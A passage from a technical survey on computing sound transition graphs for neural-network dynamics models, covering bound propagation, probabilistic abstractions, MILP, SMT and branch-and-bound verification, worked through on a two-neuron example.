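The h1 terms cancel, and since h2 is at least 0, f2 − f1 is at most −0.5. The same steps give −f2 − f1 = −4·h1 − 0.5, which is also at most −0.5. From the box alone, we could only conclude that f2 − f1 is at most 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

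Together the two new bounds give |f2| ≤ f1 − 0.5, which defines the two slanted sides of the true triangle. If the smallest value of f2 − f1 in a target cell exceeds −0.5, the model cannot reach that cell. The same test works for any other direction. In the cell centred on (2, 4), the smallest value is 0, at the corner (3, 3), so the cell is removed. The two bounds remove six of the 20 candidates and leave 14.

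| Enclosure | Candidates | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Box from linear bounds, lower slopes at 1 | 42 | 33 |
| Box from interval arithmetic | 25 | 16 |
| Box from linear bounds, lower slopes at 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Exact bounding box | 15 | 6 |
| Box from linear bounds, lower slopes at 0, with the two diagonal bounds | 14 | 5 |
| Exact successor set | 9 | 0 |

Adding two directions to a loose box therefore does slightly better here than making the box exact. It also takes little extra computation, because each direction adds one row to the matrix that starts the final backward pass and leaves the pre-activation bounds, which take most of the computation, unchanged. In the software that Li and colleagues describe, the model is an ordinary PyTorch program, so one can add f2 − f1 to it as another output.

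An octagon bounds the sum and difference of every pair of coordinates from both sides. In d dimensions, this adds 2d(d − 1) bounds to the 2d bounds of the box, which is 60 more bounds for six coordinates. Many of them may be useless for a given cell. In the example, the other two octagon bounds, f1 − f2 ≤ 8.5 and f1 + f2 ≤ 8.5, remove no further candidates. A poor choice of slopes can also make a bound useless. With the lower slopes at 1, the bound on f2 − f1 is 7.5, which is looser than the 3.5 that follows from the box.

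The five remaining spurious candidates are the column of cells centred on f1 = 6. Bounding the output in more directions will not remove them, because the convex relaxation barrier applies to every such bound and the linear program over separate triangles allows points in all five cells. Removing them requires either the joint constraint on both neurons or an exact query.

### Keeping the linear bounds

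Bound propagation gives each output a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of x. The box uses only the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one. We can instead keep both functions and test each candidate cell with a linear program. We check whether the source cell contains a state x where, for every coordinate, the lower function is at most the top of the target cell and the upper function is at least the bottom. If no such x exists, the model cannot make the transition. The program has one variable per state coordinate, and we need to run it only for cells that overlap the box.

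If every neuron is stable on a cell, the lower and upper functions coincide and the test is exact. The test can then rule out candidate cells that the bounding box would include. For example, if the model rotates a square cell by 45 degrees, the bounding box has twice the area of the successor set.

In the two-neuron example, however, the linear program removes nothing. With the lower slopes at 0, the functions are:

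- 0.5 ≤ f1 ≤ 2·x1 + 4.5
- x2 − x1 − 2 ≤ f2 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2

The lower function for f1 is a constant, so it no longer reflects that f1 has to be large wherever f2 is. At x = (1, 1), the functions allow f1 = 0.5 and f2 = 4 together. All 20 candidates pass the test. The direction f2 − f1 gave a better result because the h1 terms cancelled before we replaced any neuron with a line, and they can no longer cancel once we have bounded f1 and f2 separately. Extra directions therefore work better when unstable neurons cause most of the error, and the linear program works better when the network is nearly linear on the cell. We can also use both tests together, since each is sound on its own.

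Shen and Chou keep the linear functions because they analyze many steps in a row. They require the lower and upper functions to have the same slopes, so the output is a single linear function of the input plus an error interval. The next step can start from this form, which preserves the correlations between state variables. This helps less with a transition graph, because each step starts over from a whole cell.

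### From yes or no to probabilities

Adams and colleagues were early to carry out the whole procedure for neural dynamics models, and their models include noise. The next state is f(x) plus a Gaussian random vector, and a controller chooses the network f from a finite set at each step. This noise makes every transition possible, so target cells differ in how likely the system is to reach them.

The likelihood depends on where in the source cell the system starts. Adams and colleagues first rotate and rescale the state space so that the noise is independent in each coordinate with standard deviation 1, and they lay the grid in the new coordinates. If the next state without noise is z, the probability of landing in a target cell is then a product with one factor for each coordinate i:

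Φ(u_i − z_i) − Φ(l_i − z_i)

Here the target extends from l_i to u_i, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Different states x in the source cell give different z, so the transition probability varies, and the method computes a lower and an upper bound on it.

For example, suppose the noise-free next state z has a single coordinate, enclosed in [0, 2], and the target is [3, 5]. The probability of landing in the target is largest at z = 2, where it is 0.157, and smallest at z = 0, where it is 0.001. If looser bounds on the network had given the enclosure [0, 3], the upper bound on the probability would have risen to 0.477. Looser bounds thus widen the probability intervals in a model with noise, whereas they would add spurious transitions in a model without it.

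Proposition 1 of the paper constructs the enclosure. A box-shaped cell in n dimensions has 2^n corners. At each corner, the lower and upper linear functions give a rectangle of possible outputs. The successor set lies in the convex hull of these rectangles because every x in the cell is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear function's value at x is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. The hull contains exactly the points that the linear program above allows. In the two-neuron example, it is the whole box [0.5, 6.5] × [−4, 4], because the rectangles at (1, 1) and (1, −1) already span it.

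The next step is to find the largest and smallest probability over the hull. The logarithm of the probability is a concave function of z, so standard convex optimization finds the maximum, and the minimum lies at one of the hull's vertices.

To avoid a separate optimization for every pair of cells, Theorem 1 replaces the hull with its bounding rectangle. Each coordinate can then be optimized separately, in closed form. The probability of hitting an interval is largest when z_i is as close as possible to the interval's midpoint and smallest when it is as far away as possible. The maximum is therefore at the midpoint if the rectangle's side contains it, and otherwise at the end of the side nearer the midpoint. The minimum is at the end farther from the midpoint.

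Many targets share these points. In each coordinate, a target interval lies below the rectangle, lies above it, or overlaps it. Intervals on the same side of the rectangle all lead to the same two values of z_i. If the rectangle overlaps four columns and five rows in the middle of a grid, there are (4 + 2) × (5 + 2) = 42 groups of targets, whether the grid has 100 cells or a million. The method finds the two points once for each group and then evaluates the product for each target.

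The rectangle makes the probability intervals wider. In their experiments, Adams and colleagues used it for all upper bounds and for the lower bounds on targets outside the rectangle. For targets that overlap the rectangle, they computed the lower bound from the vertices of the hull. They report that this balanced precision and speed well, but give no figures for the precision lost by using the rectangle.

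### Three case studies on a laptop processor

The experiments start with a coarse grid and refine it in rounds. After each round, the method computes bounds, for each cell, on the probability that the controlled system will meet its specification if it starts in that cell. It then splits the cells where these bounds are far apart and the probabilities of entering the cell are uncertain. It splits each of these cells along the dimension that the linear bounds stretch most.

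The text of the paper begins with a car, while the appendix lists a two-dimensional system first, so the two sets of experiment numbers don't correspond. Matching them by dimension gives:

| System | Actions | Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Cells at the end | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 4 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Three-dimensional car | 7 | 4 × 50 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
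| Five-dimensional | 3 | 5 × 100 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

These times include computing the control strategy. For the five-dimensional system, building the abstractions took 1.5 of the two hours. The final abstraction has 15,000 × 15,000 × 3 = 675 million combinations of source, target and action to bound.

For the car, which had to overtake an obstacle, refinement also produced a final partition with about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution. In five dimensions, 15,000 cells spread evenly would give fewer than seven intervals per coordinate. That was still enough to settle a large part of the domain, where the specification almost always or almost never holds.

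### Assigning probability to lists of cells

Using a separate probability interval for each target loses information in much the same way as a box does. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) describes the intervals as covering the valid probabilities of all points in the source cell, and calls the result a relaxation of the original Markov chain. The relaxed model can combine a probability from one point with a probability from another, even if no single point has both.

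*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) keeps more of the structure by dividing the noise into regions. For each source cell and noise region, it computes an enclosure of the next states and lists the target cells that the enclosure overlaps. It assigns the noise region's probability to the list as a whole, without determining which cell in the list comes next.

In their small example, there are five noise regions, each with probability 1/5, and each can lead to either of two neighbouring cells. One region can lead only to cells 5 and 6, so together they must receive at least 1/5. But no single cell is certain to receive anything, so every cell's lower bound is 0. The interval model therefore allows cells 5 and 6 to receive nothing. Attaching each region's probability to its whole list of possible cells rules this out.

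On a three-dimensional unicycle with 27,001 cells and 101 noise regions, using lists instead of intervals reduced the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success from 0.497 to 0.260. Building the abstraction was faster with lists (3.5 minutes instead of 6.6), but computing the controller was slower (24 minutes instead of 7). None of the case studies uses a neural dynamics model, but the method needs only a sound enclosure of the next states for each noise region, so bounds from CROWN or DeepPoly would work.

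### Handwriting models and latent spaces

Yang and colleagues consider dynamics without noise. Their algorithm can use any procedure that returns an enclosure, and they name the NNV toolbox and Beta-CROWN as options. They apply it to networks with 20 ReLU neurons that reproduce human handwriting movements. The partition is irregular because the method halves cells only where the sample data are dense enough for the cut to be informative. This gives 28 cells for one shape and 27 for another, so comparing each enclosure with every cell takes little computation.

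Using a different tool to compute the bounds can change the graph, because a looser enclosure produces more transitions. The paper doesn't compare tools. Two of the three properties it checks state that some path exists, for example from the starting cell to a particular later cell. Spurious transitions can create such a path, so finding one in the graph doesn't prove that the model can follow it. The third property, that every path from the starting cell goes next to one given cell, does carry over to the model if the graph is sound.

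*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) applies the overlap test to systems with too many coordinates for a grid. An encoder network compresses the state to a latent state with fewer coordinates, here two, and the grid covers the latent space. Compression creates a new difficulty, because states with the same latent value can have successors with different latent values. In the paper's example, x moves to x + y, y moves to 0.1x − y, and the latent state is the sum z = x + y. The next value of z is 1.1x, which the current z does not determine.

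They therefore use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also yields an error bound, to learn a model with an additional input c that stands for the missing information. To compute transitions, they divide the range of c into pieces and enclose the model's outputs over each combination of latent cell and piece. They then widen every target cell by the error bound in each coordinate and record a transition if any enclosure overlaps the widened target. For boxes, widening the enclosure instead gives the same answer, so the calculation with interval numbers still applies. Separate enclosures for the pieces of c also follow a curved or slanted successor set more closely than a single box would.

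Everything outside the latent grid becomes one absorbing cell, which counts as unsafe. The guarantee is weaker than strict soundness because it holds with a stated confidence of at least 99.99% and depends on assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are.

In the largest test, a neural network steered a simulated robot using 24 distance readings and the direction to its goal. The method proved that the robot reaches the goal without a collision for about 48% of the volume of a two-dimensional latent space. For a smaller system, reduced from three dimensions to two, Reed and colleagues report that bounding the neural network inside the regression model took 96 seconds on a desktop processor and bounding the rest of the model took 436 seconds. Finding the transitions from those bounds took 22 seconds, or 4% of the total.

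## Deciding a transition exactly with MILP, SMT and branch and bound

In the two-neuron example, the five cells centred on f1 = 6 are still candidate successors, although f1 never exceeds 4.5. A complete verifier can remove them by working through the cases in which each ReLU is on or off. MILP, SMT and branch and bound differ mainly in how they organize these cases and how early they can discard them.

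### The pair query as a set of constraints

A pair query asks whether a list of constraints has a solution. For the source cell around the origin and the target cell centred on (6, 0), the list is:

- the state is in the source cell: −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- the network's equations hold: z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2), y1 = 2·h1 + 2·h2 + 0.5 and y2 = 2·h1 − 2·h2
- the next state is in the target cell: 5 ≤ y1 ≤ 7 and −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1

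Any solution contains a witness (x1, x2). If there is no solution, the model cannot make the transition. Only the two ReLU equations are nonlinear. Most solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the query includes the target's upper faces even if those belong to the neighbouring cells. This can add a transition but never removes one.

The target can also be larger than a cell. Replacing the last line with y1 ≥ 5 gives a grouped query that covers all five cells centred on f1 = 6 and everything beyond them. A "no" answer rules out all five transitions at once, but a "yes" answer comes with a witness for only one cell and leaves the others undecided.

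### One binary variable per ReLU

A MILP solver accepts linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, give the usual encoding of h = ReLU(z) for an input z in [l, u]. It adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·s
- h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

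If s = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and z can't be negative because h isn't. If s = 0, the second line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z can't be positive. So s indicates whether the neuron is on. A stable neuron needs no such variable, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out, so tight bounds make the problem smaller before the search begins.

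The bounds l and u must be valid for every state in the source cell. Suppose we set u = 1 for both neurons in the example, when the true value is 2. The encoding then excludes every state with x1 + x2 > 1, and f2 can't exceed 2. The solver would report that the cell centred on (4, 4) is unreachable, although the state (1, 1) goes to (4.5, 4). Bounds from CROWN or DeepPoly are safe because they are sound.

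### How tight bounds shorten the search

The solver first lets each s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Eliminating s from the constraints gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), so this relaxation is the triangle from the linear-bound methods. If the linear program has no solution, neither does the pair query. If the solver finds a solution in which every s is 0 or 1, that solution is a witness. Otherwise, the solver picks an s with a fractional value and solves two smaller problems, one with s = 0 and one with s = 1.

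For the target centred on (6, 0), one solution of the relaxation is x = (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5 and s = 0.75 for both neurons, so the solver has to split. If we had used the valid but loose bounds l = −100 and u = 100, the relaxation would have allowed f1 to reach 202.5 instead of 6.5, and many more targets would have needed a search. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) describes the same problem in planning with neural dynamics models. Solvers rely on the relaxation for guidance, and it is poor without good bounds on the ReLUs.

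Tightening the bounds also takes time. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) study this trade-off in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*. To save time, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* computes coarse bounds first and refines only those where a tighter bound could still improve the encoding. For instance, once we know that a neuron is always on, a tighter lower bound on its input no longer matters.

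Sosnin and Tsay measured the effect on neural controllers for a linear system with four state coordinates. They trained 100 controllers with six layers of 10 neurons and bounded how far the system could go in a random direction after four steps. They limited the MILP solver to an hour per problem. They tried several ways of computing l and u, including solving a linear program or a MILP for the minimum and maximum of each neuron's input.

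| Method for the neuron bounds | Average gap between relaxed and exact optimum | Time for the bounds | Time for the final MILP | Solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.35 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear program | 5,016% | 9 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear program with a stronger relaxation | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
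| MILP | 40% | 1,126 s | 6 s | 100 |

The times for the final MILP are averages over the problems that every method solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. With exact neuron bounds, the final MILP takes only seconds, but computing the bounds takes 19 minutes. For a single query, the stronger linear program takes less time in total (357 seconds against 1,132). But the neuron bounds depend only on the source cell, so we can reuse them for every target. By these averages, the exact bounds save time from the fourth query onwards.

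A one-step query on a small dynamics model should benefit less from tighter bounds than four steps of a six-layer controller, which form a very deep network where bounds can loosen over many layers. For controllers with a single layer of 60 neurons, all methods solved all 100 problems. The exact bounds cut the final solving time from 63 seconds with interval arithmetic to 8 seconds, but they took 431 seconds to compute and would have to be reused for about 19 queries to beat the best alternative.

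### Reluplex and Marabou

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution when its variables are, for example, real numbers. It can express a ReLU as a choice: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. With n ReLUs, a solver that makes these choices one by one may have to try 2^n combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays the choices as long as possible.

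SMT verifiers such as Reluplex start from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Simplex assigns every variable a value, allows some values to violate their bounds, and corrects the violations one at a time. Reluplex also treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input v, two hidden neurons with inputs v and −v, and an output y equal to the sum of the neurons' outputs. The query asks whether v in [0, 1] can give y in [0.5, 1], which is a pair query with one coordinate. The solver proceeds as follows:

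1. All variables start at 0. This violates y ≥ 0.5, so the solver sets y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, it raises the output of the first neuron to 0.5.
3. The input of that neuron is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU, so the solver sets it to 0.5.
4. That input equals v, so v becomes 0.5. The input of the other neuron becomes −0.5, and its output stays at 0.

All constraints now hold, and v = 0.5 is a witness. The solver found it without splitting any neuron into separate on and off cases. In the experiments, it split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other variables, and splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest. When a split leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the earlier decision that caused it and undoes every later step.

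The test networks came from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for drones, and had five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two general SMT solvers answered none and two others answered two each. The optimization solver Gurobi answered three within a second or so and timed out whenever it had to split. Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds. Harder properties took far longer. For one of them, Reluplex completed 41 proofs in an average of about 2.7 hours each and timed out on four more networks.

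These times are from 2017, but one set of results still helps in choosing a grid. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that small changes to all five inputs never change the network's advice. Around the slowest of their five test points, the proof took 14,560 seconds for changes of up to 0.1, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 6 seconds for 0.01. Halving the region's width from 0.1 to 0.05 made the proof about 11 times faster. But covering the larger region takes 32 of the smaller ones, so if they were all equally hard, the total time would almost triple.

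Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it combines a specialized convex optimization procedure with abstract interpretation (the approach behind DeepPoly) and spreads the search over several processors. It also accepts some nonlinear operations besides ReLU.

### A proof with three leaves

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a claim by Bunel and colleagues that the SMT and MILP methods are both special cases of branch and bound. Branch and bound computes a bound on a quantity over the whole source cell, stops if the bound settles the question, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats on each part. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes these bounds with linear bound propagation instead of solving a linear program at every step.

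In the example, we want to prove that f1 never reaches 5, but linear bounds over the whole cell only show that it is at most 6.5. We therefore split the cell on the first neuron, by the sign of x1 + x2. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, h1 is 0 and only h2 still needs an upper line. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, h1 is exactly x1 + x2, but the line for h2 is still too loose, so we split that part again on x1 − x2.

| Part of the source cell | Linear upper bound on f1 | Maximum | Result |
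|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2·x1 + 4.5 | 6.5 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 + 2.5 | 4.5 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 3·x1 + x2 + 2.5 | 6.5 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 4·x1 + 0.5 | 4.5 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 0.5 | 4.5 | proved |

The three proved parts, the leaves of the search tree, cover the whole cell, so f1 is at most 4.5 everywhere in it. This bound removes all five spurious cells centred on f1 = 6 and, together with the two diagonal bounds, leaves exactly the nine real successors. If the grid covered only [−5, 5] × [−5, 5], the same proof would remove the spurious transition to the outside.

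There are four combinations of on and off, but the proof needed only three leaves because one split was enough on the negative side. In larger networks, most of the reduction in work comes from proving branches like this one before every neuron has been split. The choice of which neuron to split also affects the number of branches and the running time. *Beta-CROWN* compares a rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound with a rule that also computes actual bounds for the best few candidates. On 100 queries about an image classifier, the second rule reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

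### Making bounds respect the split

Each maximum in the table is over the whole source cell, although most rows apply to only part of it. This caused no problem there, but it can make a bound loose. For example, in the part of the cell where both neurons are on, f1 = 4·x1 + 0.5. Minimizing this over the whole cell gives a lower bound of −3.5, at x1 = −1. But no state with x1 = −1 has both neurons on, and the true minimum in this part is 0.5. No unstable neurons are left, so further neuron splits can't improve the bound.

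*Beta-CROWN* solves this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. In this part, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 are both at least 0, so subtracting β1·z1 and β2·z2 can only make the expression smaller:

f1 ≥ 4·x1 + 0.5 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 2, all terms in x1 and x2 cancel, and the bound becomes 0.5, which is exact. If a split fixes a neuron as off, its input z is at most 0, and the verifier adds β·z instead. In a deeper network, these terms change the coefficient of z when the backward pass reaches that neuron, and the substitution continues as before.

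Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize the multipliers β and the lower slopes α together by gradient steps and stop at any time. With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best α and β give a bound equal to the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. If the verifier also tightens the pre-activation bounds during the optimization, the final bound may be tighter than that optimum.

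The multipliers also reveal on/off combinations that no state can produce. For example, both neurons are unstable in the source cell [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1], but they can't both be off, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 1. If the verifier tries this combination, f1 is the constant 0.5, and giving both splits the same multiplier β yields f1 ≥ 0.5 + 2β·x1 ≥ 0.5 + β. This bound grows without limit as β increases, so the part must be empty. CROWN without multipliers can't detect empty parts, and *Beta-CROWN* gives this as the reason that CROWN alone, combined with branch and bound, isn't a complete verifier.

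### Splitting the source cell during a query

A verifier can split the source cell instead of the network's neurons. It cuts the cell in two, bounds the network on each half and repeats this on any half that is still undecided. The pieces are discarded after the query, so the source cell remains a single vertex in the graph.

Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing the cut. The simple rule halves the longest side. The other multiplies each side's width by the size of the corresponding coefficient in the linear bound, and halves the side with the largest product. In the example, the bound 2·x1 + 4.5 doesn't depend on x2, so the second rule cuts x1:

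| Range of x1 (all x2 from −1 to 1) | Upper bound on f1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 3.17 | proved |
| [0, 1] | 5.83 | cut at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | 4.10 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | 5.30 | cut at 0.75 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 4.39 | proved |
| [0.75, 1] | 4.94 | proved |

Four boxes are enough to prove that f1 stays below 5, but the longest-side rule needs nine if it cuts x1 whenever the sides are equal.

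Input splitting suits dynamics models because they usually have few state coordinates. Halving every side of a box gives 4 pieces in two dimensions and 64 in six, but an image with 784 pixels would give 2^784. A smaller box also tightens the bounds on all neurons and may make many of them stable, whereas a neuron split directly fixes only one. Each piece is still a box, so the bounds need no multipliers. Input splitting also works for tanh, sines and products, which have no on and off states.

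Its weakness is that boxes can't follow a slanted kink. The bound 4.94 proves f1 < 5, but no finite number of boxes would prove f1 ≤ 4.5 in this way. The box that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains states on both sides of x1 = x2, so the second neuron is unstable in that box and its upper line is too high at the corner. Neuron splitting proves f1 ≤ 4.5 with three leaves. For transitions, the weakness of boxes matters when the successor set comes very close to a target cell or touches its face. If there is a gap between the two sets, small enough boxes will separate them.

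For control problems, Li and colleagues recommend that α,β-CROWN start with a gradient search for a counterexample, which for a pair query is a witness. If the search fails, α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds once for the whole input box. If these are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound on the input and keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes, where they may be easier to find.

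### Exact ranges still leave spurious transitions

A complete method can also answer an enclosure query by computing the exact minimum and maximum of each output. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) describes how the tool Sherlock does this. To maximize an output, Sherlock runs a local gradient search until it stops improving, then uses a MILP solver to look for a state where the output is higher by at least a small amount ε. If there is one, the local search resumes from it. If there is none, the maximum is less than ε above the best value found.

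In the example, exact ranges still leave the six spurious cells that lie inside the bounding box but outside the successor set. Pair queries can remove them because they require a single state to put both outputs in the target cell. For example, the target cell centred on (2, 4) requires y2 ≥ y1, which contradicts the diagonal bound y2 − y1 ≤ −0.5 that follows from the network's equations, so the solver's first linear program has no solution. The same argument or its mirror image removes the other five cells, so none of the six queries needs a split.

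Dutta and colleagues found the same loss when they analyzed many consecutive steps. They combined Sherlock's output ranges with a tool for differential equations to follow a system with four state variables and a controller of 300 neurons. The errors became too large after two control steps. When they replaced the controller's range with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, the analysis continued for at least 20 steps.

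Verifiers based on bound propagation may fail to settle a pair query even after splitting every neuron. To rule out the cell centred on (2, 4), they have to prove that every state satisfies at least one of y1 < 1, y1 > 3, y2 < 3 and y2 > 5. Li and colleagues bound all such conditions together and accept a part of the source cell once one condition holds throughout that part. But where both neurons are on, f1 ranges from 0.5 to 4.5 and f2 from −4 to 4, so none of the four conditions holds throughout, and there are no neurons left to split. The verifier then has to cut the source cell, add the bound on f2 − f1 or solve a linear program for this part.

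### Writing down the whole successor set

Another exact approach is to compute the successor set itself and then compare it with the targets. Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, represent sets by a formula with two kinds of variables:

y = Gc·ξc + Gb·ξb + c, subject to Ac·ξc + Ab·ξb = b

Each entry of ξc can be any number from −1 to 1, and each entry of ξb must be −1 or 1. Each choice of ξb gives a convex piece, so a hybrid zonotope with n binary variables is a union of up to 2^n pieces. For a ReLU network, a binary variable can encode whether a neuron is on, and the representation is exact.

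The method first builds a set that contains every state in the domain together with its next state. Intersecting this set with a source cell and keeping only the next states gives the successor set, so we can build the large set once and use it for all source cells. Checking whether the successor set overlaps a target still requires finding suitable values of ξb, which is again a MILP. For sines and products, Siefert and colleagues use linear pieces with error bounds, so the result is an enclosure rather than the exact set.

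### The worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that the decision problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. A proposed witness is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "q1 or q2 or q3" that must all be true at once. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when the formula is true. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

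In this construction, the inputs lie in one box and the outputs must lie in another, so the result applies to pair queries. Unless P = NP, no algorithm answers all pair queries in polynomial time, and the known complete methods can take time exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

But the construction uses one network input for every variable of the formula, whereas a dynamics model on a grid has only a few inputs. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes divide the space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. In a layer of 60 neurons with four inputs, states can therefore produce at most 523,686 of the 2^60, or about 10^18, combinations of on and off neurons. Each further layer of the same size can multiply the number of regions by up to the same factor, so deciding transitions exactly may still be infeasible for deep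 networks. A solver benefits from the smaller number only if it rules out impossible combinations early, for example with β multipliers.

### Smooth activations

A tanh network has no linear pieces, so no finite number of neuron splits makes it linear. One option is to approximate each activation by line segments and use a solver for piecewise-linear networks. Katz and colleagues describe an early method of this kind for sigmoid networks. It refined the approximation after each false counterexample and could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. A "no" answer is sound only if the encoding includes the approximation error.

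The other option is input splitting with linear bounds, which get tighter as the boxes shrink. In both cases, the verifier can usually settle a query only up to a tolerance. It can prove that the successor set does not intersect the target, or find a state whose next state lies inside the target. If the successor set only just touches the target or passes very close to it, the verifier may do neither in a reasonable time.

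### When a query runs out of time

If a query times out, crashes or runs out of memory, its transition must stay in the graph, just as it does when the verifier returns "unknown". With this rule, a complete verifier is still sound when it stops early.

When the solver is maximizing an output instead of answering yes or no, it can report both the largest value it has found and an upper bound on the maximum at the time limit. Only the upper bound is safe to use in an enclosure. For example, if we stopped the three-leaf proof after its first split, the solver might have found only the state (0.5, 0.5), where f1 = 2.5. An enclosure that ended at 2.5 would omit real transitions. The proved bound would be 6.5, the larger of 4.5 and 6.5, so all five spurious cells would stay in the graph.

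Unfinished queries can take up much of the computation. The results in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) include 17 consecutive queries from one benchmark family that each ended as unknown after an hour. If these had been pair queries, they would have taken 17 hours of computation without removing any transitions.

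## Combining cheap bounds, sampling and exact queries

A complete verifier can decide whether any transition is possible, but a grid has too many pairs of cells to run an exact query on each. Bounds on the next state rule out most target cells, and running the network on sample states confirms many of the others, so the verifier only has to check the few that remain. In the two-neuron example, linear bounds with two extra directions leave 14 candidates. Sampled states confirm nine of them, and one grouped query rules out the other five.

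### The procedure

For each source cell, the combined method works as follows:

1. Compute bounds on the next state over the whole cell, and store the bounds on every neuron's input.
2. List the target cells that are compatible with the output bounds, and delete all other transitions.
3. Run the network on a set of states from the source cell. Each next state is in some target cell, so mark that transition as confirmed.
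4. Where useful, run a gradient search for witnesses to the transitions that are still undecided.
5. Send the remaining candidates to a complete verifier, in groups where possible. Delete a transition if the answer is no, and confirm it if the verifier returns a witness.
6. Keep every transition that the verifier failed to decide in time.

| Step | Can it prove a transition absent? | Can it prove a transition present? |
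|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the next state | Yes | Only if the whole enclosure lies in one target cell |
| Sampling and gradient search | No | Yes |
| Complete verifier | Yes | Yes, with a witness |
| Timeout | No | No |

Only a proof ever deletes a transition. A poor sample therefore can't make the graph unsound, although it leaves more work for the verifier.

α,β-CROWN already uses a similar sequence for single queries, although it searches for a counterexample before it computes any bounds. Li and colleagues note that the order can vary. For a grid it makes sense to start with the bounds, because one set of bounds serves every target cell. Cai, Fan and Bak combined simulations with certified bounds over a whole grid for their image-based controller. The rule for timeouts also has a precedent. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*,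 treat a timeout as "satisfiable" when they search for the inputs that determine a classifier's answer, because this keeps the result sound. The full procedure for transition graphs follows from what each step can prove, but none of these works tests it as a whole.

### Finding witnesses

Running the network on one state tests that state against every target cell at once. In the example, running it on 25 evenly spaced states, with x1 and x2 each set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, confirms all nine real successors. For instance, (0.5, 0) goes to (2.5, 0), and the corner (1, 1) goes to (4.5, 4). The same spacing in six dimensions would require 15,625 states per cell, so sampling states at random is more practical there.

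Random states can miss successors that only a small part of the source cell reaches. In the example, a uniformly random state has a 2.3% chance of reaching the cell centred on (4, 4). A sample of 100 states misses that cell about 9% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses it less than 0.1% of the time. Adding the source cell's corners to the sample finds the (4, 4) cell immediately. A six-dimensional box has only 64 corners, so they are usually worth including.

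Gradient search looks for a witness to one particular transition. It measures how far the next state is from the target cell, moves x a small step in the direction that reduces this distance, and moves x back to the nearest point of the source cell if it has left. Suppose the target is the cell centred on (4, 4), which covers [3, 5] in both coordinates, and we add up the distances in the two coordinates. With a step size of 0.1, the search goes as follows:

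- The state (0.5, 0) goes to (2.5, 0), which is too low in both coordinates.
- The first step leads to (0.9, 0.4), which goes to (4.1, 1.6). Only the second coordinate is still too low.
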